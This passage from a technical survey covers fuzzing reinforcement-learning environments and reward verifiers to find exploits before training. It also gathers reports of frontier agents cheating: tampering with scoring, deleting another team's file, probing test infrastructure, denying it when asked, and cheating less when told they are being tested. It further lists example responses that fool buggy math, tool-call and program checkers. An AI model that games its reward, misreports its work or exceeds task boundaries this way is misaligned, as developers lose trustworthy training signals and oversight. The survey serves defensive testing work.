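
Random testing found the second-most crashes on both simpler tasks, and on CARLA it still found more than CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz. To find more crashes than random testing, a method has to raise the share of tests that crash by a larger factor than it reduces the number of tests run. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz's tests were 3.1 times as likely to crash the agent as random ones, but random testing ran 3.4 times as many tests and found slightly more crashes. In CARLA, a single test takes around 18 seconds, nearly all of it simulation, so every method ran about 2,000 tests and the ranking depended on the share that crashed. That ranking is uncertain because the number of crashes varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 55 percent of the mean for MDPFuzz and 68 percent for QDFuzz.

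CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz drop seeds so aggressively that they ran out of seeds to test, and both stopped finding crashes within four hours on MountainCar and eight hours on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz was given 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker run, so it probably dropped each seed after one crash.

These results contradict those of He and colleagues, who reported that CureFuzz found 658 crashes on BipedalWalker and MDPFuzz found 126. Differences in code probably explain much of the reversal. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that MDPFuzz often spent more time computing densities than running tests, and that about 20 percent of its BipedalWalker mutations changed nothing. Kang and colleagues cited this replication as their reason for using an updated version of MDPFuzz that they describe as lightweight.

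Mazouni and Gotlieb also rewrote MDPFuzz from scratch and gave each method 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. MDPFuzz found at least as many faults without its density model as with it on every task, and 175 percent more on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. This fits with Kang and colleagues' results, because the time spent choosing tests counts when methods get equal hours but not when they get equal numbers of tests.

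A large number of crashes can also come from very few kinds of failure, so a high crash count may add little for someone fixing bugs. Kang and colleagues grouped the crashing trajectories into clusters of similar behavior. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes formed only 2 clusters, while random testing's 157 formed about 6 and G-Model's 188 formed about 10. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz and random testing produced the most clusters, about 16 each. SeqDivFuzz had the most varied configurations there, with 8 clusters of configurations against 2 for every other method, but its robots fell in only 2 different ways.

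Kang and colleagues recommend combining fuzzers, partly because different methods rarely found crashes from the same starting seeds. This is weaker evidence if the seeds include mutated ones, since two programs making small random changes to 63 numbers will rarely produce the same list. Their retraining experiment is stronger evidence. After they retrained the BipedalWalker agent on G-Model's crashes, G-Model found 14 percent fewer crashes but random testing found 28 percent more, so the retraining did not fix the problems that random testing had been finding.

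### From failing agents to undeserved success

All of these fuzzers search for starting conditions from which an agent wrongly fails, but a tester of environments needs to find behavior that the environment wrongly lets succeed. In Chang's modification of the game RimWorld, for example, an update accidentally deleted the decimal point from the value 0.01 in a data file, leaving 001, which the game read as 1. Any character wearing underwear then became immune to bullets, fire and explosives. Nothing crashed, but nearly 50 bug reports arrived overnight. A fuzzer searching for ways to get characters killed would have missed the bug, because it would have rated every episode with underwear as a success for the agent.

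To turn such a fuzzer around, the tester has to change nearly every part of it:

| Part | Testing an agent | Testing an environment |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Starting configurations, with a fixed policy | Action sequences too, and more than one policy |
| Oracle | The agent fell, collided or ran out of time | The agent earned reward while breaking an invariant or failing a stricter measure |
| Feedback | Keep inputs that lower reward | Keep inputs that raise reward or reach something new |
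| A start that no policy can solve | Discard it | Look at it |

The change to the input matters most. A trained policy tends to do the same few things from every starting state, so a fuzzer that varies only configurations would never make a well-trained walker dive onto its hips. Such a fuzzer could still find bugs that depend on the terrain, such as a slope where the walker's feet sink into the ground.

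For feedback, CureFuzz's score can be adapted to favor high reward by reversing the sign in $e^{-\alpha R}$ and replacing $R$ with its rank among the saved runs. Without the ranking, $e^{\alpha R}$ grows so quickly that one exploit worth a million points would take over the search. The sensitivity measure needs no change, because a large jump in reward after a small change in the start is suspicious whether the reward rises or falls. High reward also comes from playing well, so it can guide the search but cannot serve as the oracle that decides whether a run found a bug.

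Wilkins and Stathis (2022), in *Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games*, describe game testing in terms of fuzzing, with the agent's actions as the inputs. They treat exploring a game and recognizing its bugs as separate problems, and note that work on exploration often assumes bugs that are easy to recognize. Comparing a player's height with a fixed limit will catch a fall through the floor. Checking that the player is inside an irregularly shaped playable area is harder, especially if the area changes during play. Without a check that detects a bug, a search can reach it thousands of times without reporting it, and running the search longer won't help.

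The best evidence that mutation also helps find bugs in environments is that searches that mutated actions directly found wall jumps in Super Mario Bros. and endless points in Montezuma's Revenge. Kang and colleagues' ranking is much less informative about environments because it counts only the agent's failures. Speed should also help, because a faster search tries more inputs in the same time.

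MDPFuzz's density model, which favors novel state sequences, performed poorly in agent testing, but that result may not apply to searches for exploits. In agent testing, falling reward already guides the search toward a crash, so novelty adds little. Many exploits earn no reward until the last step, so a search for them has little besides novelty to guide it. A tester can check whether novelty helps by planting a few bugs and running the search for an hour with the novelty rule and an hour without it.

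### Training agents to find holes in a map

Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at the game company Electronic Arts used reinforcement learning to search for bugs. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they built small test maps for a first-person shooter and planted faults in them. One map had a wall with no collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops characters from passing through. Agents earned reward for moving toward a goal and lost the same amount for moving away, and they soon learned to walk through the wall.

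A scripted agent did not find the shortcut because it followed a navigation mesh, a map of walkable routes that developers prepare in advance, and the mesh marked the wall as solid. The example agent that Wilkins and Stathis provide also uses built-in navigation. That is reasonable for their aim of spotting visual faults, but it would be a poor choice for finding holes in walls.

A second map had five areas where a character would get stuck. Bergdahl and colleagues plotted where agents were when their episodes timed out, and the points clustered visibly in all five. This check requires no knowledge of the map and takes almost no extra work, so it is worth adding to any search. A reward curve would miss these areas, because an agent that learns to avoid them shows no sign of them in its final behavior.

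The hole in the wall was probably easy to find. Agents sensed their surroundings partly through 12 rays cast in different directions. In most game engines such rays detect collision shapes, so a wall without one may have been invisible to the agents. The hole also lay on a shorter route to a goal. Agents would have had no reward for going through a similar hole on the far side of the map, so a tester should move the goal around and train again.

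Early in training, agents spread evenly over the map, but once fully trained they kept to a nearly optimal path. A tester who examines only the final policy will see at most one exploit, so testers should also keep the logs from early training.

Training took between 50 million and a billion frames, depending on the map. One machine trained the agents while four others ran the game, and together the agents took about as many actions per second as 3,000 human players would. In the map with the missing collision mesh, they needed 88 million frames to reach 80 percent of the maximum reward.

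### The Q*bert bug

An optimizer can also find a bug that nobody planted. In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their color. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained agents to play Q\*bert with an evolution strategy, a very simple optimizer from the 1970s. In each round, the optimizer made 798 copies of a neural network with small random changes to the weights, ran each copy for one episode, and moved the original network's weights toward those of the 50 best copies.

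One agent finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game made the cubes blink and kept awarding points instead of moving on to the next level. The researchers did not know why.

The agent couldn't do this reliably. The researchers tested the same network in 30 episodes, each starting with up to 30 steps of doing nothing, and 22 ended with a low score. The average was 263,242, so the other eight must have scored close to a million each. A tester who saw one high-scoring episode and tried to reproduce it from five different starts would have had about a one in five chance of failing every time. The bug would not have shown up in the median score. For finding exploits, the highest-scoring episode is more useful than the average, and the tester needs its exact starting conditions to replay it.

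Whether training found the bug also depended on luck. The researchers trained two other agents with the same method and settings, and these averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Three more agents, trained with a more elaborate evolution strategy, averaged at most 12,775. A single training run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an environment has no exploit.

### Dividing the budget

How a tester divides the time should depend largely on the simulator's speed. Random testing in CARLA ran 2,377 episodes of at most 200 steps in 12 hours. At that pace, the 88 million frames that the Electronic Arts agents needed would take about three months. BipedalWalker could simulate the same number in roughly eight hours, excluding the time for network updates.

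| Method | Fast simulator | Slow simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 20 percent | 10 percent |
| Mutation from saved states | 40 percent | 70 percent |
| Training | 30 percent | 10 percent, starting from an existing policy |
| Held back | 10 percent | 10 percent |

These shares are a starting guess. Random play should go first in either case because it needs almost no setup, exposes faults in the oracle and the saving code while they are still easy to fix, and gives a baseline rate of finds for judging the other methods. In a slow simulator, each episode takes long enough that it is worth choosing where to start it, so mutation gets most of the time. Half an hour of recorded human play is an easy way to fill its archive with places that random actions would not reach.

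Within the part of the budget set aside for training, several short runs with different seeds and goals are more likely to find bugs than one long run. Only one of the three Q\*bert agents found the bug, and the Electronic Arts agents covered most of the map before they had learned much. If the environment will later be used to train a language model or a robot for weeks, at least one run should use the same reward and training algorithm, so that it searches for exploits the way the later training will.

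The reserved time should go to the method finding the most distinct bugs per hour, with the hours people spend reviewing its reports included. Ranking methods by flagged runs would favor one like MDPFuzz on CARLA, which produced the most crashes but the fewest distinct kinds of crash. A method that has found nothing for a while should still keep a small share of the time, because patching a bug found by one method changes what the others can reach.

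## Searching the reward code used to train language models

When developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train a language model on math or programming problems, most of the environment is the verifier that grades the answers. The reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

A verifier is usually easier to fuzz than a simulator. Many verifiers are short enough to read in full, and each check stands alone, so the tester needs no archive of saved states. They are also fast. If checking a math answer takes a millisecond, one processor core can check 43 million answers in 12 hours, while random testing in CARLA completed only a couple of thousand episodes in that time. A verifier's input is text that the model controls completely, so the model could in principle write any string that a fuzzer can, whereas a saved game state may turn out to be unreachable.

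Code coverage also becomes useful again, because a math checker may have separate branches for fractions, percentages and decimals. A response that reaches a new branch is worth keeping and mutating further.

### Accepted but wrong

Ray, whose example of a checker that accepts the first number in a response came up earlier, works through the whole process on a small scale. The search looks for silent false positives. For a response $c$, let $A(c)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts it and $T(c)$ be 1 if it is correct. A silent false positive is a response with

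$$A(c) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad T(c) = 0$$

When a verifier accepts a wrong answer, nothing crashes, and the reward looks the same as one for a correct answer. A model can find such answers without seeing the verifier's code, because training reinforces the responses that earn reward. Rejecting a correct answer is also a fault, but it doesn't reward the model for getting things wrong.

False positives do more harm when a model can produce them reliably. Suppose a verifier accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.10, so training still favors correct answers. Now suppose the accepted 10 percent are instead all the wrong answers of one kind. An answer of that kind always earns 1, more than a correct answer earns on average, and may be much easier to write.

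According to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), training with a noisy verifier still produces the right policy in a simple model of RLVR as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, but systematic false positives can make training stall or collapse. The paper also cites an experiment in which making half the training verifiers too permissive reduced the model's true capability by 7 points.

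### A small fuzzing campaign

Ray's program has five stages:

1. Write seed tasks, each with a prompt, the correct answer and a specification of what the verifier should accept.
2. Generate responses by applying different kinds of mutation, and label each one correct or incorrect.
3. Run every response through two verifiers, one with planted bugs and one stricter.
4. Save one record for each result.
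5. Compute all the statistics from the saved records.

A response that the buggy verifier accepts but the strict one rejects is a candidate exploit. This form of differential testing works better here than for physics engines because the tester deliberately writes the second verifier to be stricter.

Ray planted bugs in checkers for math answers, tool calls and short programs. A tool call is a request to run other software, such as a calendar. Models usually write it in JSON, a text format of named keys and values. The table lists the main bugs, with invented responses that would exploit them. The math examples answer the question "What is 17 + 25?"

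| Checker | Bug | A response that exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Accepts the first number anywhere | "42 looks too high. Final answer: 41" |
| Math | Ignores contradictory final answers | "Final answer: 42. Final answer: 41" |
| Math | Allows too much numerical error | "Final answer: 42.3" |
| Tool call | Checks only that the required keys are present | A meeting request with the wrong date |
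| Tool call | Ignores extra keys | An email with an additional recipient |
| Tool call | Keeps only one value when a key appears twice | An email with two different "to" entries |
| Tool call | Extracts JSON from surrounding text | A valid call inside a sentence advising against it |
| Program | Runs only the tests that the model can see | A list of the visible tests' answers |
| Program | Accepts printed text as a result | A program that prints the expected answer and computes nothing |

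The first bug also causes some correct responses to fail. A response that begins by restating the problem as "17 + 25 = 42" would fail because its first number is 17.

Ray ran the fuzzer ten times with different random seeds. On average, the buggy checkers accepted 83 percent of the wrong math answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs, while the strict checkers accepted none.

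### What the percentages measure

These figures depend heavily on which wrong answers the fuzzer generated. For tool calls, Ray lists eight kinds of mutation, and the buggy checker accepted about seven eighths of the responses, so it probably caught one kind and missed the other seven. A model in training would produce a very different mix of wrong answers.

The speed of a search also depends on how many of the responses it draws from are exploits. Ray ran a search over a fixed pool of response templates, using only the reward as feedback. It found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 math trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four tries in all of them. If each try is a random draw, a 94 percent success rate in two tries implies that about $1 - \sqrt{0.06} = 76$ percent of the math pool consisted of exploits. A search over responses from a model that writes an exploit once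 in a thousand responses would take far longer.

Ray also tried keeping the exploit candidates and mutating them again, much as a fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code. After one round, the share of exploit candidates among the math responses rose from 51 to 100 percent. This works well for collecting variants of a known bug, for example to test a patch, but poorly for finding new bugs, because the loop discards harmless responses that further mutation might have turned into a different exploit.

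In the experiment closest to training, Ray gave each template a probability of being chosen and raised it for templates that earned reward. With the buggy math checker, the average reward reached 0.97, although the strict checker accepted only 17 percent of the responses. With the strict checker as the reward, the average reached 0.91, so a developer who compared the two reward curves would have preferred the buggy run.

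### Adding one check at a time

To find out which fixes mattered, Ray added checks to each buggy verifier one after another and counted the wrong answers that still got through.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted as checks are added |
|---|---|
| Math, 120 wrong answers | 100 at first; 28 after requiring a marked final answer; 28 after rejecting contradictions; 0 after tightening the tolerance |
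| Tool calls, 500 wrong answers | 437 at first; 374 after checking the tool's name; 187 after checking the values; 124 after rejecting extra keys; 62 after rejecting duplicate keys; 0 after requiring nothing but JSON |
| Programs, 100 wrong answers | 55 at first; 26 after requiring returned values instead of printed text; 0 after adding hidden tests; still 0 after checking the function's name and adding a time limit |

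The contradiction check removed no false positives, but it ran after the marker check, which may already have removed the responses it would have caught. To learn what a single check contributes, a tester should also remove it from the finished verifier and see which false positives appear. The time limit removed no false positives either, but it keeps infinite loops from hanging the verifier.

Ray then ran some of the same responses through software that developers already use. The math checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the prose but not as a marked final answer. Whether this is a bug depends on the task, because a developer who never asked for a marked answer might be happy to accept these responses.

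A second math checker, based on the algebra library SymPy, accepted none of the 60 incorrect responses. Ray warns that a checker can achieve this by parsing fewer formats, and this one failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers, but the SymPy checker might reject some correct answers in a set with more varied formats.

In the third result, the validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls. This doesn't show that its rules work, because jsonschema failed to parse any of the calls and the test never reached those rules. A fuzz test of a verifier should count parsing failures separately from rejections and include some correct responses to check that the verifier can accept anything at all.

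### From toy checkers to real ones

Ray's results show that the workflow can find bugs, but not how common bugs are. The bugs were planted, the tasks were toy problems such as addition and reversing a string, and Ray trained no language model. The training experiments also relied on the strict checkers to decide which answers were correct. Those checkers accepted no wrong answers from a fuzzer, but the fuzzer was built around the same list of bugs, so they might still accept wrong answers of other kinds.

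A tester who starts from a solution known to be correct doesn't need to rely on a second checker. *Gaia2* altered the correct actions in ways known to either preserve the solution or break it, then checked whether the verifier accepted the preserved solutions and rejected the broken ones. The labels "correct" and "incorrect" are reliable because they follow from the alteration. But this method only tests actions close to the correct solution, and a model's actions can differ from it much more, as they did when the agent filled its actions with complex code.

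Real verifiers have similar faults. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* collects several results. The verifiers released with MathConstruct, a set of math problems, accepted all 127 invalid solutions to which the test applied. The official verifier of KernelBench, a programming benchmark, missed 16.9 percent of demonstrated faults. Verifiers also reject correct work. In a sample of 150 failures from five computer-use benchmarks, 15.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong.

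Developers can automate some of these checks with hinanohart's *envfuzz*, an early version of an open-source tool meant to run before they publish an environment. It first runs scripted agents that answer correctly, answer wrongly or do nothing. Then it tries four kinds of attack: finishing without doing the work, earning credit for format alone, collecting side rewards such as those for length or keywords, and repeating information that the environment leaks.

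Several detectors look at the results, and the tool combines their scores $s_i$ as

$$S = 1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i)$$

It blocks publication if $S$ is at least 0.5 and the attacks clearly raised reward. Two detectors that each score 0.3 are enough to reach this threshold, because together they give 0.51. The tool correctly sorted all 12 environments that come with it, seven exploitable and five sound, but hinanohart wrote these to test the attacks. According to the documentation, finding no exploit does not prove that an environment is safe.

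### Using a model to search

A language model can read a task and invent attacks that nobody thought to put in a template or script. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* describes a result in which frontier models hacked 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16 percent) given only the task description. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, which uses coding agents to search benchmarks for exploitable scoring, guided by a checklist based on eight flaws that recur in past incidents.

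Models are especially useful when the task gives them a computer to work on, because the verifier then takes more than text as input. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) points out that an agent may be able to edit or fake the test run that determines its reward, or report a check that never took place. A fuzzer that only mutates answers would miss these exploits.

The Chinese company Xiaomi used a model to search for leaked answers in the training environments of its language model, MiMo. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that when a task asks for a bug fix in a software project, the fix is often already public, so an agent can download a newer release of the software and copy it. Files left over from building the project can also reveal the answer. The developers cleaned up the environments and then had a "hack agent" probe them for remaining leaks. They fixed what it found and ran it again, until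 it could no longer exploit any of the environments.

That stopping rule is sensible only if the hack agent is good at finding exploits. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the MiMo-V2.6 environments Xiaomi released had leaks in their Git logs, the record of changes to a project's code. It is uncertain whether the hack agent had cleared these environments. If it had, it overlooked one of the first places a programmer would look for a published fix.

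### Labeling exploits during a trial run

Developers can also use training to search for exploits. Before the real training run, the developer does a trial run with a prompt that asks the model to look for unintended exploits and, whenever it finds one, to write "CHEAT:" and an explanation before using it. Exploits that work earn reward, so reinforcement learning makes them more common, and the developer can find them by searching the outputs for "CHEAT:". The developer checks and fixes them, continues the trial until no new ones appear, and then trains a fresh copy of the model with the normal prompt.

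As in ordinary training, reward steers the search toward the highest-scoring exploits, but the developer discards the trial model, so any bad behavior it learns doesn't carry over. The evidence so far is limited to one environment, where the method worked but was tested very little.

This method can miss exploits because a model can label only what it recognizes as an exploit. A model has to decide deliberately to edit a test file, so it will probably label that. But it may learn to flatter the people who rate it without ever reasoning about doing so, and if it already flattered people before the trial, its behavior doesn't have to change. To find what the labels miss, the developer should also look for unlabeled responses that earned high reward but failed a stricter check.

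False labels are a smaller problem because they only waste reviewing time. The developer can give the model extra reward for each confirmed exploit and a small penalty for each false label. But the reward then depends on the person or program that confirms exploits, and the model may learn to fool them.

### Paying for bug reports

A related proposal would continue the search during the real training run. After finishing a task, the model learns its score. If the score seems higher than the work deserves, the model can submit a bug report instead of the answer. A valid report earns a higher reward than the exploit would have. Developers then fix the bug and put the environment back into use.

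The amounts need care. Suppose an exploit pays 1, an accepted report pays 2 and a rejected report costs 0.5. If the judge accepts a true report with probability $q$, reporting is better than exploiting only if

$$2q - 0.5(1 - q) > 1$$

which means that $q$ must be above 0.6. A model that failed the task honestly has a different incentive. It would have earned 0, so making up a bug pays off if the judge accepts more than 20 percent of false reports. The judge has to be both generous to true reports and hard to fool. People could do the judging, but training produces many responses at once, and stopping to review every report would slow it down. A model could judge instead, but training would then favor reports that trick the judge.

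The judge can avoid this problem by testing the report. It gives the report's instructions to a weaker model and measures whether that model earns much more reward than before on a random selection of tasks. A false report wouldn't increase the reward, but a useful hint about solving the tasks honestly would, so someone still has to decide whether the method is an exploit. Breaches of access are easier to confirm. If a model reports that it can read a file of hidden answers, an ordinary program can check that the file is exposed.

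Another risk is that the model could learn to stop reporting exploits if developers punish the ones it reports. The proposal's supporters suggest reinforcing only the report and leaving the rest of the response out of training. This reduces the incentive to hide exploits, but it doesn't help with exploits that the model hasn't noticed. The proposal included no experimental results.

### When the searching model finds too little

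EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows how much a search for exploits can depend on the model. The nonprofit research group built djinn, a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether a response really solved the problem. The easiest exploit requires only a particular string in a comment. In a harder one, the verifier computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the program, so the program can change the inputs to ones it already has answers for. Hints in the problem descriptions make it possible to work out each exploit.

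Reinforcement learning mostly didn't bring out the exploits, though the researchers had expected it to. They trained models from the Qwen 3 family, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Much of that gap was accidental, because some of the flawed verifiers had too few tests and also passed honest attempts that contained mistakes. Nobody had planted that fault, but a tester would want to fix it too.

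The small models in *SimHack* learned to use loopholes much more readily, but there the prompt already named the function they had to write.

EleutherAI then trained several models directly on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent, while Qwen dropped below 5 percent. These models are old and fairly small, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between the two prompts. A tester who relied on Qwen without asking it to hack would have concluded that most of the verifiers were fine.

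Even when asked for exploits, both models missed about two thirds of the unfamiliar types. It makes sense to search with several models, ask for exploits explicitly, and include at least one model as capable as the one that will train in the environment. Khalifa and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* complements this search with a controlled environment that keeps the reward separate from true success. Researchers can use it to watch whether a model starts exploiting a known flaw during training, whereas Ray looks for flaws before training starts.

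### How often current models cheat

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic exploit flawed tasks far less often than most others, at least by default. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further figures from the same test.

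| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The uncertainty ranges are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

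Other tests from 2026 found more cheating, mostly in slightly older models. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives cheating rates ranging from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The models searched the web for answers, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), most of them would not admit it when asked. Reading the models' reasoning didn't catch every case either, so a search that depends on models labeling their own exploits may miss some.

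In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, and excluding them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 percent. Stricter prompts reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the infrastructure. A developer who sees fewer exploits after changing the prompt should check whether the kind of exploit has changed too.

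Low rates may partly reflect models recognizing that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a planted temptation to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 percent. The author calls the results tentative because they came from a couple of days' work and a single change to the prompt. Fable 5.2 also exploited a programming task whose flaws had not been planted as a test.

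A model that rarely exploits a flawed verifier before training may still learn to exploit it during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases how often models exploit flawed specifications. Even if only 0.8 percent of responses contained an exploit, about 40 percent of groups of 64 responses would include at least one that training could reinforce.

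For a tester, the prompt and the examples an agent sees may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent did. When these agents were given a new problem and shown no cheats, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents who had seen none before.

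Testers can give the searching agents a few earlier exploits as examples, much as a fuzzer starts from a corpus. Most agents will probably copy them at first, so the tester should patch the bugs they exploit before the search begins.

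## Recording and ranking the exploits found

A search left running overnight can flag thousands of runs, most of which will repeat the same few bugs. Before anyone can fix them, the tester has to work out how many distinct bugs there are, describe each so that someone else can trigger it, and decide which matter most.

### Replaying and shortening

The tester first replays each run to see whether the oracle fires again. One replay is often not enough, because many simulators can produce different results from the same actions. Small differences in rounding, timing or the order in which processor threads finish can add up over an episode. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites a study of simulated driving in which, in some setups, up to 74 percent of the tests could pass on one run and fail on another. As with the Q\*bert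 bug, a real exploit can fail several replays in a row, so it is worth replaying a find ten times before discarding it.

Next, the tester removes everything the exploit doesn't need. The standard method is delta debugging. According to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), it began as a way to simplify Mozilla browser bug reports, which often contained long web pages or lists of user actions that were mostly irrelevant. The method cuts the input into parts, tries each part alone, then tries leaving out one part at a time. Whenever a smaller input still triggers the exploit, it continues from that one. If none does, it cuts the input into smaller parts.

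Suppose an exploit has eight actions but needs only the third and the sixth. Neither half of the sequence works alone, so the method divides it into four pairs. The exploit still works after the method removes actions 1 and 2, and then 7 and 8, but it fails if either middle pair is removed. The method then tries removing single actions, and drops 4 and 5. The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one remaining action breaks the exploit.

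A 1-minimal input isn't always the shortest possible. If a character steps left and then right before a precise jump, removing either step puts the jump in the wrong place, but removing both does not. In games and simulators, deleting an action also makes later actions happen earlier, so it is safer to replace actions with "do nothing" first and delete the idle steps afterward.

A program that shortens exploits must check that each shorter input still triggers the oracle, not just that it still earns reward. For example, the response "42 looks too high. Final answer: 41" fools a math checker that accepts the first number. If the program shortened this response as far as it could while still earning reward, it would end up with "42", which is the right answer. If it also requires the answer to be wrong, it will stop at something like "42. Final answer: 41".

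When results vary between runs, each attempt to shorten an input has to be run repeatedly, which is slow. Valle and colleagues saved time by accepting a shorter input provisionally, checking it thoroughly later, and returning to an earlier version if it failed. They tested this on an elevator controller, a wheeled robot and a robot arm. For the elevators, whose tests can cover a whole day of passengers, the method removed 83 to 97 percent of the input on average. Repeating each check 40 times instead of 10 raised the average time from 40–100 minutes to 3–6 hours and did not reliably improve the result.

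The shortened inputs often triggered the failure more reliably than the originals, because the deleted parts had added randomness. This helps with debugging, but the tester should also record the original success rate, since an agent in training will come across the exploit in its longer, less reliable form.

### Grouping by cause

Suppose a simulated warehouse robot earns one point whenever a parcel enters a bin, and a search finds three exploits:

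| Find | What it looks like | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| A | A parcel falls out through the bottom of the bin, and the robot scores with it again | The bin's collisions are still off after a reset |
| B | A parcel slides in through the side of the bin | The bin's collisions are still off after a reset |
| C | A parcel flies in through the side of the bin | The parcel crosses the side between two collision checks |

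The simulator briefly turns off the bin's collisions to empty it. If the episode ends while they are off, the reset code doesn't turn them back on, so parcels can pass through the bottom and sides in the next episode. Find C has a separate cause. The side of the bin is 2 centimeters thick, and a parcel thrown at 3 meters per second moves 3 centimeters between collision checks, so it can be outside at one check and inside at the next.

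Someone sorting the exploits by video would group B with C and leave A by itself. A programmer who then fixed the reset would be puzzled to see parcels still going through the side. The shortened inputs are a better clue to the cause, because A and B both need the end of the previous episode, while C works after any reset. A tester who replays exploits only in a fresh copy of the simulator will therefore reject A and B as false alarms. Before discarding an exploit, it is worth replaying the preceding episode as well.

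Software testers commonly group crashes by call stack, the list of functions that were in progress when the program stopped. They count two crashes as the same bug if the last few functions on their stacks match. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes grouping crashes instead by comparing which code each input reached, or by tracing the bad data backward from the crash.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) tested the first two methods on 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a small tool that makes the names of C++ functions readable. Programmers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 later versions of the tool, ran every input on each, and noted which change stopped it from crashing. Nearly all the crashes came from nine bugs. AFL's rule, which compares the code reached, counted about 57,000 different crashes, and call stacks gave 595. Call stacks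 also merged different bugs, since about 16 percent of the stacks appeared with more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both had stacks that also appeared with other bugs, so a tester who kept one input per stack could have discarded both.

Call stacks don't help with most exploits because most exploits don't crash the program. The tester could record the stack when the robot earns its point, but it would contain the same few functions for A, B, C and every legitimate delivery. A stack recorded when an invariant fails would only lead to the code that checks the invariant.

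Exploits in reinforcement learning environments can be grouped by the fix that stops them, but the tester has to write the fixes. The tester takes the shortest exploit, works out its cause, writes a trial fix, and replays all the other exploits with the fix in place. Those that stop working probably share the cause, and the tester repeats the process with the rest. Three thousand exploits with 20 causes would take about 20 rounds.

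The fix has to address the cause, though. A rule that counts only parcels entering from above would stop both B and C, which have different causes, and leave A working. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* examined every code change that stopped a crash, and split one because it contained five separate fixes. In a simulator, a fix can also shift the timing so that a recorded exploit misses by one frame while the bug is still there. Trying a few small variations of the recording will usually reveal this.

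### What a record should contain

A record should cover one cause, with a shortened input for each way of exploiting it. For the bin, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment version | Warehouse 1.4, with the versions of the physics engine and other libraries |
| Starting state and random seed | Fresh process, seed 7, then one episode that ends while the bin is emptying |
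| Shortest input | 31 actions for B and 58 for A, saved as files; B worked in 20 of 20 replays |
| Cause | The reset doesn't turn the bin's collisions back on |
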